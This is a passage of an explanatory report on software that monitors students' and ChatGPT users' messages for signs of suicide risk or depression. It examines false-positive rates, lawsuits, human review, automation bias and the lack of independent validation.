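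Monitoring may also discourage pupils from seeking help. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*, nine current and former students allege that Gaggle frequently intercepted messages about mental health before they reached teachers, counsellors or parents. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports that the district has since switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods. A judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for breaking the state's open records law. A jury trial on whether the monitoring itself is lawful is due in January 2027.

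The strongest evidence of benefit comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compared 65 counties that had sustained use of Beacon, another monitoring tool, with 1,236 that didn't. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The paper states that causal inferences are limited. Counties whose schools buy such software may also have hired counsellors or recovered from the pandemic differently, and the comparison doesn't show whether the pupils Beacon flagged were the ones who benefited.

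### Detecting distress in chatbot conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A rate this low makes false alarms very hard to avoid. Among a million users, 1,500 would have such conversations. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% would flag 1,485 of them and 9,985 other people, so only 13% of its flags would be correct.

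The 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason. If one user in 1,000 set off a false alarm and OpenAI didn't correct for this, false alarms would make up two thirds of the estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. In the report, OpenAI doesn't say how often its flags are right or how many cases they miss.

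It does report that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were suicidal or depressed. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance. If the clinicians had judged half the replies desirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, and a less even split would lower it.

OpenAI's system doesn't grade depression. The company chose psychosis and mania as its new mental health focus partly because its work on suicide and self-harm already addressed the most acute depression. Someone with moderate depression and no suicidal thoughts falls outside both categories.

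OpenAI already notified parents of signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account, and in May 2026 it extended such alerts to adult users. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative to be alerted. When software flags a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff review the case before any notification goes out, aiming to finish in under an hour. The notification contains no chat details, which protects the user's privacy but means that the contact can't tell a real crisis from a misread one without asking. Unlike pupils in most monitored schools, these users choose to take part and pick who gets the alert.

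A message can also look harmless until the reader knows what came before it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety summaries that record warning signs from one conversation for use in later ones. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make a later, harmless conversation look dangerous, much as earlier counselling sessions kept depression scores high after clients had recovered.

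### What human reviewers need

Human review is the usual safeguard against such errors, but many vendors don't advertise it. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school surveillance companies. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, and only six reported having a human review team.

A reviewer who sees only a score and a highlighted sentence can do little more than approve it. To catch the errors that earlier sections describe, the reviewer needs:

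- the passages behind the score, with enough surrounding text to recognize a quotation, a story or another person's illness;
- the date of each passage, which would have identified the old poem before anyone went to the girl's home;
- a list of symptoms for which the text gives no evidence, marked "unknown" instead of zero;
- the length of the text and the number of passages the software scored;
- the share of similar flags that turned out to be right in the same setting.

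Even then, reviewers may defer to the software, which psychologists call automation bias. The Lawrence figures give mixed evidence of this. School officials rejected almost two thirds of the alerts, even though Gaggle's process includes human review before an alert reaches a school. The company's reviewers may have trusted the software too much, or they may have forwarded doubtful cases because they considered a missed suicide far worse than a false alarm. The officials may also have deferred to the software on some of the alerts they accepted.

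An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same texts but show only one group the scores, some of them deliberately wrong. If reviewers who saw a falsely high score rated the writer at greater risk than the other group did, the score would have influenced them. Reviewers can reduce this influence by recording their own judgement before seeing the score.

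Another option is to ask the writer whether the interpretation is correct. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school app that does this when it detects a possible sign of danger. If the pupil says no, a member of the clinical team checks the chat within 24 hours. If the pupil confirms a severe issue, the app gives them a self-report measure of suicide risk, directs them to a hotline and notifies school staff. The severity grade therefore comes from the pupil's answers, not from the software's analysis of the text. If a pupil in danger says no, a day may be too long to wait for the clinical team's check.

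### Recommendations and unvalidated products

Professional bodies and researchers recommend stronger checks, but their advice doesn't oblige vendors to validate their products clinically. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that there wasn't enough data to know how well monitoring software identifies pupils at risk of suicide. It pointed schools to recommendations that they evaluate a product fully before buying it and tell families how it works. Morales Gil and colleagues call for clear clinical protocols and professional supervision.

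Products with no independent validation are in wide use. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* studied MMGuardian, a phone app that scans children's messages and browsing and sends alerts to their parents. The app has flagged over 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk. Its algorithm is proprietary, and nobody outside the company has validated the alerts, so it is unclear how many of these cases involved a child in danger.

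*Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* argues against large-scale automated prediction of suicide and for voluntary monitoring within existing care, such as after discharge from hospital. Base rates support part of this. If 30% of the people in a clinic's follow-up programme are depressed, 71% of those flagged by the test with 85% sensitivity and specificity will be depressed, compared with 33% in the general population. But specificity may be lower in the programme, because patients who aren't currently depressed may still write about past episodes, treatment and other distress.
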